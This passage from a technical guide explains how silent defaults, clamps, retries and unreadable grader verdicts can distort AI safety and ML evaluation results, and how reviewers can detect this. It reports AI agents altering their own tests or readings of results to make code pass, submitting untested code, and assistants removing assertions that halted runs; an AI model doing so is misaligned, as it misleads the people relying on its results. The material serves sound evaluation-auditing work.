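| Counted as harmful | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Read by a person | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Model A looks clearly safer when unreadable cases are counted as safe. A standard significance test would support this, because if the models were equally safe, a gap of 3.5 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Leaving the unreadable cases out hardly helps, because half of A's unreadable answers are harmful, compared with 9% of its other answers. Counting them as harmful reverses the ranking.

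An accurate report gives the rate of harmful answers as a range. If h of n answers have the verdict "harmful" and u have no verdict, the true rate lies between h/n and (h + u)/n. That gives 8% to 16% for model A and 11.5% to 12.5% for model B. B's range lies entirely inside A's, so we can't rank the two models from these results.

The range has width u/n, so testing more prompts doesn't narrow it if the grader keeps failing at the same rate. For model A the width is 8 points, about twice that of the 95% interval from testing 1,000 prompts. An experimenter who reports only the usual error bars leaves out the larger uncertainty.

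Reviewing the 90 unreadable cases would settle the matter. If there are too many to review, a random sample helps a lot. For example, finding 10 harmful answers in a random 20 of model A's 80 cases would narrow its range from 8 points to about 3 (10.5% to 13.5%).

### What Inspect does with errors

Researchers often run evaluations in an existing framework, whose defaults determine what happens to failed cases. One example is Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer can return a verdict, raise an error or mark the case as unscored. Only verdicts count in the average. When Inspect's built-in graders can't read a verdict in the grading model's output, they mark the case as unscored and don't query the model again.

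For the two models above, Inspect would report 8.7% and 11.6%, and record 80 and 10 unscored cases beside them. Readers can calculate the ranges from these numbers, but not if a paper gives only the percentages.

The unscored count can also be too low. Researchers often run each prompt several times, and Inspect then averages the attempts before it counts unscored cases. If one of a prompt's two verdicts is unreadable, the default average uses the other, and the prompt counts as scored. Suppose an experimenter runs 1,000 prompts twice each and 8% of the verdicts are unreadable at random. About 160 of the 2,000 verdicts would be unreadable, but Inspect would report only about 6 unscored prompts. The log keeps the individual attempts, so a reviewer should count the unreadable verdicts there.

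Other failures do enter the average, mostly as a score of 0.

| Event | What Inspect does by default |
|---|---|
| The scoring code raises an error | Stops the run |
| The model's answer lacks the required format | Scores it as incorrect |
| The model returns an empty reply or refuses | Usually scores it as 0, though the details depend on the scorer |
| The provider's content filter blocks a reply | Continues and scores whatever the model produced |
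| The model reaches a time, message or token limit | Scores whatever exists, nearly always as incorrect |

These choices are sensible for a capability test, where a model that runs out of time has failed the task. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, a result of "incorrect" suggests that the model is safe. Suppose an agent needs 40 messages to break into a test computer and the limit is 30. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* states that reaching a limit causes an early exit, not an error, so the agent scores 0 and looks harmless. A limit can also confound comparisons between models. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, guidance for a public collection of tests built on Inspect, points out that some models use more turns because they write a plan before each tool call. It recommends having a capable model attempt the task to confirm that the limit is high enough.

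A refusal is a valid zero if the test measures whether a model complies with dangerous requests, but not if it measures whether the model could do the dangerous task, since a model that refuses may still be able to do it. A block by the provider's filter is evidence about the provider's whole service, which may behave differently from the model alone. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes a setting, `fail_on_refusal`, that records refusals as errors rather than zeros.

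An assistant seems most likely to change `fail_on_error`, the setting that stops a run at the first error, because it can prevent the run from finishing. With `fail_on_error=0.1`, Inspect allows errors in up to 10% of cases and leaves those cases out. A run of 1,000 prompts could then finish normally with 100 results missing, and the possible harm rates would span 10 percentage points.

Automatic retries can also change the measured harm rate. In a constructed example, an agent behaves harmfully in 20% of its attempts, and half of the harmful attempts crash the test environment. Out of every 100 attempts, 10 harmful and 80 harmless ones finish. If the program retries every crash until an attempt finishes, the measured harm rate is therefore 10 out of 90, or 11%. UK AISI warns about this kind of shift and advises checking whether retried cases have different results from the others. Inspect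 records the errors behind each retry, so the reviewer can make this check from the log.

Inspect also has a fallback for the grader. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that if the experimenter doesn't name a grading model, the model under test grades its own answers. In a comparison of two models, each would then have a different grader, and a lenient grader would make its own model look safer. Setting the grader role to `required=True` makes the program raise an error if no grading model is named.

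### Other frameworks, other defaults

*tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError*, a documentation page from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a different approach in the company's training and evaluation library. If the library can't read the grader's reply, or the test environment crashes during grading, the library scores the case as a failure with a reward of 0 and keeps the error in the record of that attempt.

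If a score of 1 means "harmful", this rule gives the two models in the example harm rates of 8.0% and 11.5%. If 1 means "safe", the same rule counts every unreadable case as harmful, and the rates become 16.0% and 12.5%. The reviewer therefore needs to find out what 0 means in each evaluation before deciding whether a default is cautious.

NVIDIA's garak scans language models for many kinds of unwanted output. According to garak's *FAQ*, an attempt counts as failing if a detector registers a hit. A detector that looks for offensive words will find none in an empty reply, so a model whose connection returns only blank text could pass. Garak's *Reading the results* shows result lines such as "ok on 17/20", which at least give the number of outputs the detector judged. A reviewer can compare that number with the number the test should have produced, then read a few of the outputs.

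Some harnesses extract an answer from the model's text with a fixed pattern. *Common Pitfalls*, from EleutherAI's widely used lm-evaluation-harness framework, lists patterns that don't match a model's output format among the things to check when a score looks odd. A safety score that is wrong in the hoped-for direction may not look odd, so it is better to run this check every time. The framework can apply several extraction methods to the same outputs and score each separately. If a strict pattern and a lenient one give different harm rates, the extraction is affecting the result.

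Individual benchmarks add their own rules for which results count. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* tests how often a model helps with 324 forbidden requests. A grading model classifies each answer as a refusal or not and rates how specific and convincing it is. The overall score runs from 0, when every answer is a refusal, to 5. The program skips any grader reply with missing or invalid fields, so an average near 0 is reassuring only if the grader returned valid ratings for nearly all the requests.

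### Have corrections changed published scores?

There seems to be no public example from 2025 or 2026 of a published safety score changing because someone corrected how unreadable or failed cases were handled. This absence is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because finding one usually requires the original outputs and someone willing to grade them again.

The closest evidence comes from UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists repairs to Inspect. Until October 2026, two of Inspect's scorers gave a perfect score when standardizing the reference answer's format left an empty string. Other fixes that month addressed truncated logs that Inspect had read as empty, and errors from a model provider that had reached some agents as malformed success messages. The changelog doesn't report whether any of these faults affected a published result. Even a well-maintained framework can contain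 such faults, so a reviewer should record its version number.

A researcher who has kept the model's outputs can check an old result by scoring them again, without generating new answers. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that scores a saved log in this way. Grading models usually have some randomness, so the researcher should also rerun the old scoring code to see how much the result changes without any repair.

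### Image classifiers that looked robust

Robustness researchers learned about this problem a decade ago. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. To test a classifier, researchers run a program that searches for such changes, usually by following the gradient. If the program finds none, either the classifier is robust or the search has stopped working.

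Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then trained a second network of the same size on the first one's output probabilities, again using T. The second network then ran without the division. On one network, the success rate of the search for adversarial examples fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed this to a reduction in the gradients by a factor of 10^30.

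The smaller gradients made the test unreliable. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. Without the division, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to zero when its logit is more than about 100 below the largest. The gradient of softmax is zero when every probability is exactly 0 or 1, so the search had no direction to follow and the network looked robust.

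Carlini and Wagner repaired the test by scaling the logits back down and making two smaller changes. At a temperature of 100, the repairs raised the success rate from 0.45% to 96.4%. On a network with no defense, the repaired test had a success rate of 86%. They note that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adjusted the test to suit distilled networks, but it gives no evidence that distillation helped.

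The longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports that the success rate in the original evaluation fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Raising the temperature had increasingly disabled the test, which produced the kind of steady trend that researchers often take as a sign of a real effect. With a better test, the size of the change needed to fool the network had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), and the search succeeded every time. Rounding didn't account for every failure, since one older search method still failed after the logits were scaled down, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

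Two years later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. All nine papers reported robustness even against a tester with full access to the network. Seven of the defenses relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or useless for the search. Repaired tests defeated six of these seven completely and one partially. One defense's accuracy fell from the reported 46% to 9%, and another's fell from 32.8% to zero.

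These counts don't measure how often numerical faults mislead safety research, because some of the seven defenses contained steps that have no usable gradient by design, and others relied on randomness. But at least one defense, which randomly switched off parts of the network, also had a numerical fault. Its backward pass divided by numbers very close to zero, and the gradients exploded. After Athalye and colleagues fixed this and averaged the gradient over several random draws, the network's accuracy fell to zero at the standard size of change.

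Athalye and colleagues list five signs that the test may be at fault:

- A search that takes one step finds more failures than a search that takes many.
- A search without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- Random changes find failures where the gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the failure rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes doesn't raise the failure rate to 100%.

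The last sign is especially useful because the right answer is known in advance. If the program may change an image without limit, it can turn any picture into a different one, so a working test must always succeed.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a test works. Athalye and colleagues wrote that the signs might miss some cases, but other researchers began to treat them as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticized this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defenses that add random noise to the network. I think it is better to follow Carlini and Wagner's more general advice and find out why a test found no failures.

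The same problem can arise in any safety test that uses gradients to search for bad behavior in a language model. A clamp or a call to `nan_to_num` can set the gradient to zero and stop the search without raising an error. The program should save the size of the gradient and the value being optimized at every step. If both stay flat for one model but not the other, the test worked on only one of them.

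### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the experimenter already knows the test should find something. The simplest kind for a safety evaluation is a set of stored answers that people have judged harmful. The program should run them through the same grader, verdict search and averaging code as the new answers, and the reviewer should confirm that they are scored as harmful.

If the program catches all n controls, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That is 26% for 10 controls, 6% for 50 and 3% for 100. A few controls are enough to detect a grader that has stopped working, but not one that misses a tenth of the harmful answers.

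Harmless controls are necessary too, because a grader that calls everything harmful would catch every positive control. With both kinds, the experimenter can correct the measured rate. Let d be the share of harmful controls that the grader catches, f the share of harmless controls that it wrongly flags, and p the true rate of harmful answers. The measured rate is

m = d·p + f·(1 − p), so p = (m − f)/(d − f).

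If m is 8%, d is 60% and f is 1%, the true rate is about 12%. With 100 harmful controls, the uncertainty in d alone gives a range of roughly 10% to 14%. Ordinary error bars don't account for the grader's errors. When researchers use a grading model to compare systems, Inspect Evals recommends a similar approach: collecting 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger grader, using them to calibrate the grader's scores, and collecting more if the intervals are too wide.

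The correction works only if the controls resemble the answers under test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that grading models become unreliable when the type of attack, the model under test or the data changes. A grader may return readable verdicts for all the short, blunt harmful answers but not for model A's long ones. It is therefore better to take some controls from each model and each type of prompt in the experiment and label them by hand.

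Errors can also make a model look worse than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* points out that an attack can accumulate false positives by generating many candidate answers. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and the program tries up to 100 answers per prompt, stopping at the first one flagged, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 87% of prompts (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). The harmless controls should go through the same number of attempts.

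Stored answers test only the grading. To test the whole program, the experimenter should also run a model known to fail, such as one without safety training, and check that its harm rate is high. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the experimenter can use what Inspect Evals calls a gold solver, a simple program that submits the known solution and should score 100%. If it doesn't, a zero for the real model means little. The experimenter should also run a model that returns only empty text. The evaluation should report that it has no valid answers. If it reports a harm rate of 0% instead, it would do the same when a real model's connection fails.

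Even with good controls, a reviewer should read some of the cases that scored as safe. This takes longer for agents because their transcripts can be long. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* studies 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 cybersecurity tasks, and many of the transcripts exceed 10,000 words. A reviewer can't read them all closely, but a random sample of each model's failed attempts can show whether the agent lacked the skill, refused, ran out of messages or had a broken tool.

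The experimenter should spread the controls through the run instead of putting them all at the start. A grader that works for the first 300 prompts may hit a usage limit on the 301st, and controls near the end would then come back without a verdict.

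## Testing whether a safeguard changed the result

Reviewers can use searches and checklists to find safeguards that could have changed a result. To learn whether one did, they have to run the experiment, or at least its scoring code, and count how often the safeguard triggers, then run it again with the safeguard switched off and with it altered. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

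One constructed example can illustrate most of them. A program scores 10,000 answers in each of two conditions. The true averages are 0.500 in A and 0.390 in B, a gap of 0.110. Before the averaging step, an assistant has added `scores.clamp(min=0)`, which replaces negative scores with zero. This changes 20 scores in A and 900 in B, and the affected scores average −0.8 in each condition. The clamp raises A's average by 20 × 0.8/10,000 = 0.0016 and B's by 900 × 0.8/10,000 = 0.072. The program reports 0.502 and 0.462, a gap of 0.040, so the clamp has removed nearly two-thirds of the effect.

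A significance test does not show whether a safeguard changed the result. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is about 0.007, so a gap of 0.040 is still more than five standard errors from zero.

### List the safeguards

The searches from the earlier sections cover the code as it stands now. The change history adds when each safeguard appeared and sometimes why. With the version-control program Git, this command prints the changes that added or removed a matching line:

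```
git log -p -G'clamp|nan_to_num|except|assert|1e-' -- '*.py'
```

A commit message such as "fix NaN in loss" means that someone saw the failure, so the safeguard has probably fired on real data, and results from before and after that commit may not be comparable. Deleted lines matter too, because an assistant may have removed an assertion that kept stopping the run. If an agent worked for hours and committed only once, the commit history will be nearly empty, and the reviewer needs the agent's session log instead.

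For each safeguard, the list should give its line in the code, what it does when triggered, whether the research plan specifies it, and which experimental conditions execute it.

### Count the firings in each condition

The program should count the safeguard's changes and also add up how far they moved the values, because 900 changes of 0.0001 would be harmless. This replacement for the floor does both and has switches for the next step.

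```python
from collections import Counter
fired, moved = Counter(), Counter()
MODE = "count"          # or "raise", or "off"

def floor_at(x, limit, condition):
    bad = ~(x >= limit)
    if MODE == "raise" and bad.any():
        raise ValueError(f"{condition}: {x[bad][:5]}")
    fired[condition] += bad.sum().item()
    moved[condition] += (limit - x[bad]).sum().item()
    return x if MODE == "off" else x.clamp(min=limit)
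```

The function counts a NaN as a firing, and the NaN turns the total in `moved` into NaN, so it can't go undetected. In the worked case, the function records 20 firings and a total of 16 for A, and 900 firings and a total of 720 for B. Dividing the totals by 10,000 gives the two shifts, 0.0016 and 0.072.

If only the clamped scores survive from an old experiment, counting those exactly at the limit can still show how large the distortion could be. Suppose no score can be lower than −2. The floor then raised B's average by at most 900 × 2/10,000 = 0.18 and A's by at most 0.004, so the true gap lies between 0.036 and 0.220. Condition A is ahead either way, but its lead could be more than five times the published one.

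### Make each safeguard raise an error

Setting `MODE` to "raise" stops the program at the first negative score and prints a few of the negative scores. The equivalent for an exception handler is to replace its body with `raise`, and the equivalent for an epsilon term is to assert that the denominator is at least 100 times epsilon.

The reviewer can then look at the inputs that triggered the safeguard, which usually explains more than any statistic. The negative scores might be valid, for instance if each score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. In that case the floor was a mistake, and the correct gap is 0.110. They could instead come from a bug, such as a length penalty that the code subtracts twice from long answers. Then neither 0.040 nor 0.110 is right, and the experimenter has to fix the bug before measuring the gap again.

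After reading the inputs, the reviewer reruns the experiment, turning off one safeguard at a time. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a system that plants bugs in working machine-learning code to test agents, similarly applies each planted change alone to the clean code and measures its effect, because a group of edits can mix real bugs with harmless ones. One more run with every safeguard off helps detect safeguards that hide each other's effects. Ten safeguards then need 11 extra runs, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

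Many of these runs take very little computation. If the safeguard acts only on scores and the program saved the raw scores, the reviewer only needs to repeat the averaging. A safeguard that acts during training requires retraining the model from the start.

### Vary the constant

Some programs can't run without a safeguard, and a clamp or epsilon term may be part of a legitimate method. In these cases, a reviewer can change the constant to test whether the result depends on it. The table shows the worked case with different floors, assuming for simplicity that every negative score is exactly −0.8.

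| Floor | Firings in A | Firings in B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 900 | 0.040 |
| −0.01 | 20 | 900 | 0.040 |
| −0.1 | 20 | 900 | 0.048 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.110 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.110 |

The constant should vary over several powers of ten, because someone who tried only 0 and −0.01 would conclude that the floor makes no difference. The firing counts help explain why the result barely changes over part of the range. It is stable at the bottom of the table because the floor has stopped firing, and at the top because moving the floor slightly barely changes what it does.

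The smallest epsilon tried must be large enough not to round to zero. A reasonable standard is that the conclusion holds across at least two powers of ten on either side of the chosen value, in runs that produce no NaN.

### EZR with and without its clamp

In *Can AI be Easy?*, Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) report this kind of comparison. Their toolkit, EZR, searches tables of options, such as software settings, for the best row. They compared two old search methods, each with and without restarts, which send a stuck search back to a random starting point. Local search accepts only improvements, while simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse option early in the search.

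A run's score depends on x, the distance of its best result from the ideal:

score = 100 · (1 − (x − best)/(median − best)),

where "best" and "median" are the distances for the best and the median row of the table. Before running the experiments, Menzies and colleagues had decided to treat any result within 0.35 standard deviations of the best row as equal to it, so that trivial differences would not count. In code, this rule is a clamp. They scored the same runs both ways, on 20 tables with 100 repeats each.

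With the clamp, three of the four methods scored exactly 100 in every repeat on 11 of the 20 tables, so those tables couldn't distinguish them. Without it, no method scored exactly 100 in every repeat on any table. On the SS-M table, local search without restarts fell from 84 to 33 when the clamp was removed, while the other three methods fell only from 100 to between 93 and 98, so the clamp had hidden most of local search's weakness there.

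The change can be this large when the median row is close to the best one. Suppose the best distance is 0, the median is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 1. Without the clamp, a result of 0.15 scores 50 points. With it, both that result and the median row score 100, because both are below 0.35.

The main conclusions did not change. Simulated annealing still matched or beat local search overall, and local search still needed restarts. However, annealing's lead over local search with restarts grew from 3 points to 6 on one table and shrank from 10 to 7 on another. Readers can rank the methods using either set of scores, but they need the unclamped scores to know how much better one method is.

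This clamp was part of the plan, so it wasn't a silent safeguard. The printed scoring function also has a lower limit of −100 on the score and a constant of 1e-32 in the denominator. A reviewer would test these two lines the same way as the clamp.

### Compare with a more exact calculation

Switching a safeguard off doesn't help if the calculation underneath is inaccurate. For a score or a loss, the reviewer can save the inputs to the suspicious line and repeat the calculation in 64-bit precision, as Yang and colleagues did for KL divergence. The reviewer can also run the code on a small case with a known answer, such as ten scores averaged by hand.

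The two results will rarely agree exactly, so the reviewer needs a tolerance. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes how Amazon sets one when it validates the training of language models. Amazon measures two kinds of noise in the gradients: the difference between two runs of the unchanged program, and the difference between a 16-bit and a 32-bit run of a trusted reference. A part of the model fails the check if its gradients differ from the reference by more than four times the larger noise value. If the two values are 0.2% and 0.5%, for example, the limit is 2%.

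Such a generous limit could miss a real fault. When that is a risk, the system also plants the fault in a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects that fault. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of which were silent.

The comparison should also cover the data, because the largest errors may not be arithmetic. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran, 2026) compared independently written programs that trained a language model on the same clinical text, using each program to check the others. The most damaging fault was a difference in how the programs formatted the text, which changed the loss on new data by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults. Recomputing everything in 64-bit would not correct such an error, because the input text would still be wrongly formatted.

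### How learning froze in Numbat

*Numbat* (Tran and Dang, 2026) contains the most detailed example of a comparison with a reference. Tran and Dang tested Numbat, a machine-learning framework written from scratch, by training a model to detect objects in photographs. They treated a popular existing program as the specification and compared Numbat with it at five levels: single operations, larger components, individual training steps, the course of training, and the final score.

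They had good reason to be thorough, because an earlier training run had stayed at about a fifth of the target score for 43 passes through the data, or a day and a half of computing, before a person noticed. The program hadn't crashed or produced a NaN, and the loss was falling. The comparison eventually revealed ten silent differences from the reference program.

Three of them together caused a standard safeguard called loss scaling to stop the model from learning. Small gradients round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, so the program multiplies the loss by a large number, initially 65,536, and divides the gradients by the same number before each step. If a gradient overflows, the program skips the step and lowers the multiplier.

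In Numbat, the starting weights were spread 2.45 times as widely as in the reference, and the normalization layers ran in 16-bit instead of 32-bit. These faults made gradients overflow more often. Training used three GPUs, and an overflow on any one lowered the multiplier for all three. The multiplier fell towards zero, and learning stopped without an error. If each overflow halves the multiplier, as in PyTorch's default settings, 40 overflows reduce it to 6e-8, and nearly every scaled gradient then rounds to zero. No further overflow occurs, so the training steps appear to succeed.

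A higher-precision check was falsely reassuring here. When Tran and Dang ran the same program in 32-bit, it recovered within seven steps, which hid the whole chain. A reviewer who uses a more precise run as the reference should therefore also compare the original, low-precision run with an independent program.

Comparing whole training runs exposed the freeze. Tran and Dang trained the reference program on the same machine for 30 passes through the data. During Numbat's full run, a monitor then checked every ten minutes whether its score had fallen more than 20% below the reference curve. The final score was 0.4956, against a published 0.502. The experiment used a single random seed, and a 20% band would miss a safeguard that lowered the model's score by a tenth. The reference run's setup also has to match exactly, because an earlier curve from a run with weaker data augmentation had set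 off a false alarm.

The repair added a safeguard, a lower limit on the multiplier. Tran and Dang report that normal behavior returned once they had fixed the other two faults, so the limit may never fire now. Only counting how often it fires could confirm that.

### Plant faults

A firing count of zero is reassuring only if the counter works. A reviewer can test the counter by deliberately introducing a fault that should trigger the safeguard and checking that the count rises, as with a positive control in a safety evaluation.

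| Planted fault | What a sound program does |
|---|---|
| Replace one score in B with NaN | Stops, or reports one missing score in B |
| Rename the data file | Stops and names the missing file |
| Rename a column the analysis uses | Stops and names the missing column |
| Fill the model's weights with NaN before loading the saved ones | Runs normally if loading replaces every weight, and otherwise produces NaN |

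The last fault comes from Wen and colleagues, who use it to catch weights that the loading code skips. The same method can catch missing results. If the program creates its list of scores with `np.full(n, np.nan)` instead of `np.zeros(n)`, any score it never fills in stays NaN and can't be mistaken for a real zero.

Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, first ran each project's own checks on the unchanged code, because a check that already fails can't reveal anything about a planted change. Shulepov then changed a random seed, a data split, the number of cross-validation folds or the version of a software package. The checks detected 2 of 23 changes. The 95% interval for the detection rate is about 1% to 28%, and 15 of the 39 planned cases never ran. Some of the changes were also mild. A sound result should survive a new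 random seed, so a check that misses a changed seed isn't necessarily poor. Even so, the low detection rate suggests that a project's existing tests offer little protection against a changed experiment.

Shulepov excluded one planted change because it had no effect. A reviewer should likewise confirm that the fault reached the code under test, for example by printing the NaN just before the suspicious line. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) raises the broader concern that planted faults may not resemble real ones. Catching a renamed column may show only that the program detects renamed columns.

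### Repeat with paired seeds

If a safeguard acts only on saved scores, the reviewer can measure its effect exactly by comparing the results with and without it, and no statistics are needed. If it acts during training or text generation, chance also affects the difference, so the reviewer should run both versions with the same random seeds and compare them seed by seed. The numbers in this constructed example are accuracies in percent.

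| Seed | With the safeguard | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 71.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 73.5 | 74.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 0.6 |

Results vary by up to four points between seeds, so a reviewer who compared the two columns as separate groups would not be able to distinguish the average difference of 0.64 from noise. Pairing the runs by seed shows that every difference is in the same direction.

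*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) uses a sign-flip test on five such pairs to decide whether a planted fault had an effect. If the fault did nothing, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, and only one gives an average as high as the one in the table, so the probability of getting that average by chance is 1/32, or about 3%. With five pairs, the probability can fall below 5% only if all five differences have the same sign and the reviewer predicted that sign beforehand. Without a prediction, the probability doubles to about 6%, so the reviewer needs at least six pairs.

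Runs with the same seed aren't always matched. A fallback that generates synthetic data uses up random numbers, so every later random choice in that run differs from the one in the other run. The comparison is still valid, but the pairing removes less noise, so the reviewer needs more seeds. Running the unchanged program twice with the same seed shows how much the results vary for other reasons, such as the order of additions on a GPU.

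### Deciding what to do

| Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|
| The safeguard never fires, and the counter does register a planted fault | Keep the result and turn the safeguard into an assertion |
| It fires, but switching it off changes the result by less than the noise | Keep the result and report the firing counts |
| Switching it off changes the result, and the replaced values were valid | Remove it and report the result without it |
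| Switching it off changes the result, and the replaced values came from a bug | Fix the bug, rerun, and report neither of the earlier numbers |
| The conclusion changes with the constant | Find a formula that needs no constant, or report the whole range |
| The program can't run without it, and no reference is available | Treat the test as inconclusive |
| A planted fault goes unnoticed | Repair the program and repeat the earlier steps |

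In Wen and colleagues' system, a check that can't complete its comparison never passes. Inconclusive tests are the ones people are most tempted to count as passes, and this rule prevents that.

In the worked case, whether to keep the floor depends on what the negative scores are. If they are valid log-probability differences, the experimenter deletes the floor and reports 0.110. If another group's published result used the same floor, also reporting the number with the floor is useful because readers can then compare results computed the same way.

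### Rules that healthy training obeys

These steps require a list of suspected safeguards. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrainCheck, a program that looks for silent errors without such a list. It records the behavior of training programs that work properly, infers rules that hold for all of them, and reports any violation in a new run.

The paper was partly motivated by a bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a large language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs. The software split the model's large layers across GPUs but gave each GPU its own copy of the small normalization layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. The training setup specified gradient clipping, a safeguard that shrinks a gradient that is too long, but the bug caused clipping to act on these layers only on the first GPU. The copies slowly drifted apart.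 The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers found the problem after 10 days, while investigating something else.

TrainCheck finds rules in three steps:

1. It records function calls and the state of the model and optimizer while a sound program runs. It then proposes rules from a few templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always contains that update".
2. It sorts the recorded examples into those that obey each proposed rule and those that break it.
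3. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups, and discards the rule if it finds none.

For BLOOM, the rule was that two sets of weights are equal if they have the same name, sit on different GPUs and belong to a layer that the software doesn't split. The initial proposal, which lacked these conditions, failed 38 times for every time it held. The final rule catches the bug within about one training step, and a run on two GPUs was enough to infer it.

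Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of its cause. Monitors that tracked loss, accuracy and gradient size detected 2 in total. TrainCheck also helped diagnose six other errors whose symptoms users had reported on GitHub without knowing the cause. It usually added less than 2% to the computation, although tiny models took up to 1.6 times as long to run. The false alarm rate stayed below 2% when the rules came from five or six example programs. That figure is probably a share of the rules, in which case several thousand rules would still produce dozens of false alarms.

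TrainCheck only partly addresses silent safeguards. It tracks models and optimizers but not ordinary Python variables, which is why it missed an error in the calculated number of training steps. It would also miss a handler that returns an accuracy of 0.0. It stores a fingerprint of each array instead of its values, so it can show that two copies differ but not how far a clamp moved a value. However, it can catch errors that a test of the model alone would miss. *torchtest2* counts 15 such errors among the 18 in TrainCheck's public collection.

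### Why the assistant's own tests are weak evidence

AI assistants often deliver experiments with passing tests. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied what such tests miss. They gave AI agents 17 programming tasks from finite-element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues then examined the 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation.

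In 71 of them (28.5%), the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. For example, the model Kimi K3 misread the meaning of a material parameter, then used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests. The tests passed, but four of the five independent checks failed.

Some of the other problems closely resemble silent safeguards. In 11 cases, the tests were too lenient to catch a meaningful error. One test allowed an error larger than the correct answer, so a program that returned zero would have passed. In 30 cases, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to suit the code. In 15, it changed the code after testing and submitted the new version without testing it. The most common problem, in 182 cases, was that the tests left out relevant situations.

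These percentages describe only failed submissions. Those are the cases in which a good test would have helped, but the percentages don't measure how often an assistant's tests are wrong in general. AI models assigned the categories, and the first three judges fully agreed on only 104 of the 249 cases.

The model that wrote correct code most often was not the best at testing it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program on the first try 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted correct code and rejected faulty code, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. When one of these models wrote the code and the other tested it without seeing the source, the estimated chance of three correct programs in a row was 85% to 89%, compared with 69% and 79% for the two models working alone in a single pass. The pairs also had far more computing time and could revise their work, so separating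 the two roles can't explain the whole improvement. The pairs still submitted 16 wrong programs out of 170.

At least some of the expected values a reviewer uses should therefore come from a source other than the assistant, such as a hand calculation, a published result or a program by a different author.

### Reading the equations from the code

All these tests require running something. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that checks input files for MOOSE, a program that simulates physical systems, without running the simulation. Each object in an input file adds a known term to the equations, so the verifier can reconstruct the equations and compare them, term by term, with the intended ones. It marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and never accepts a file with unresolved items.

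Song and colleagues tested the verifier by planting changes in the code. It accepted all 962 rewrites that didn't affect the physics, such as new variable names, whereas a direct comparison of the files' contents flagged 742 of them. Of 1,313 changes that altered the physics, it flagged 1,286 and accepted none. A reviewer can test any check the same way, by confirming that harmless edits pass and harmful ones fail.

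The verifier then showed that a successful run is weak evidence that a file is correct. Between 41% and 60% of the files that three AI models wrote and that ran described a different problem from the one requested. In a subset that the researchers solved, 56 of the 63 files with a violation gave answers more than 1% off, compared with 6 of the 48 that passed every check.

The same tool would be hard to build for a typical machine-learning experiment, because a Python script can calculate anything and doesn't list its terms. The verifier also doesn't assess numerical error, so it wouldn't detect whether a clamp fires on the experiment's data. It complements the run-time tests by catching a program that accurately calculates the wrong quantity.

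It also depends on a correct statement of what the program should do. Song and colleagues had a model write that statement from the user's request and then repair its code using the verifier's report. Three of the seven models ended up with worse code than when they simply checked their own work. The verifier had correctly reported where the code disagreed with a mistaken statement, and the models had changed correct code to match it. When an expert wrote the statement, repairing code from the report worked better than self-checking for all four models tested. So if an assistant writes both the research plan and the code, someone has to check the plan before comparing the code with it.

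## Setting rules for the assistant, the reviewers and the report

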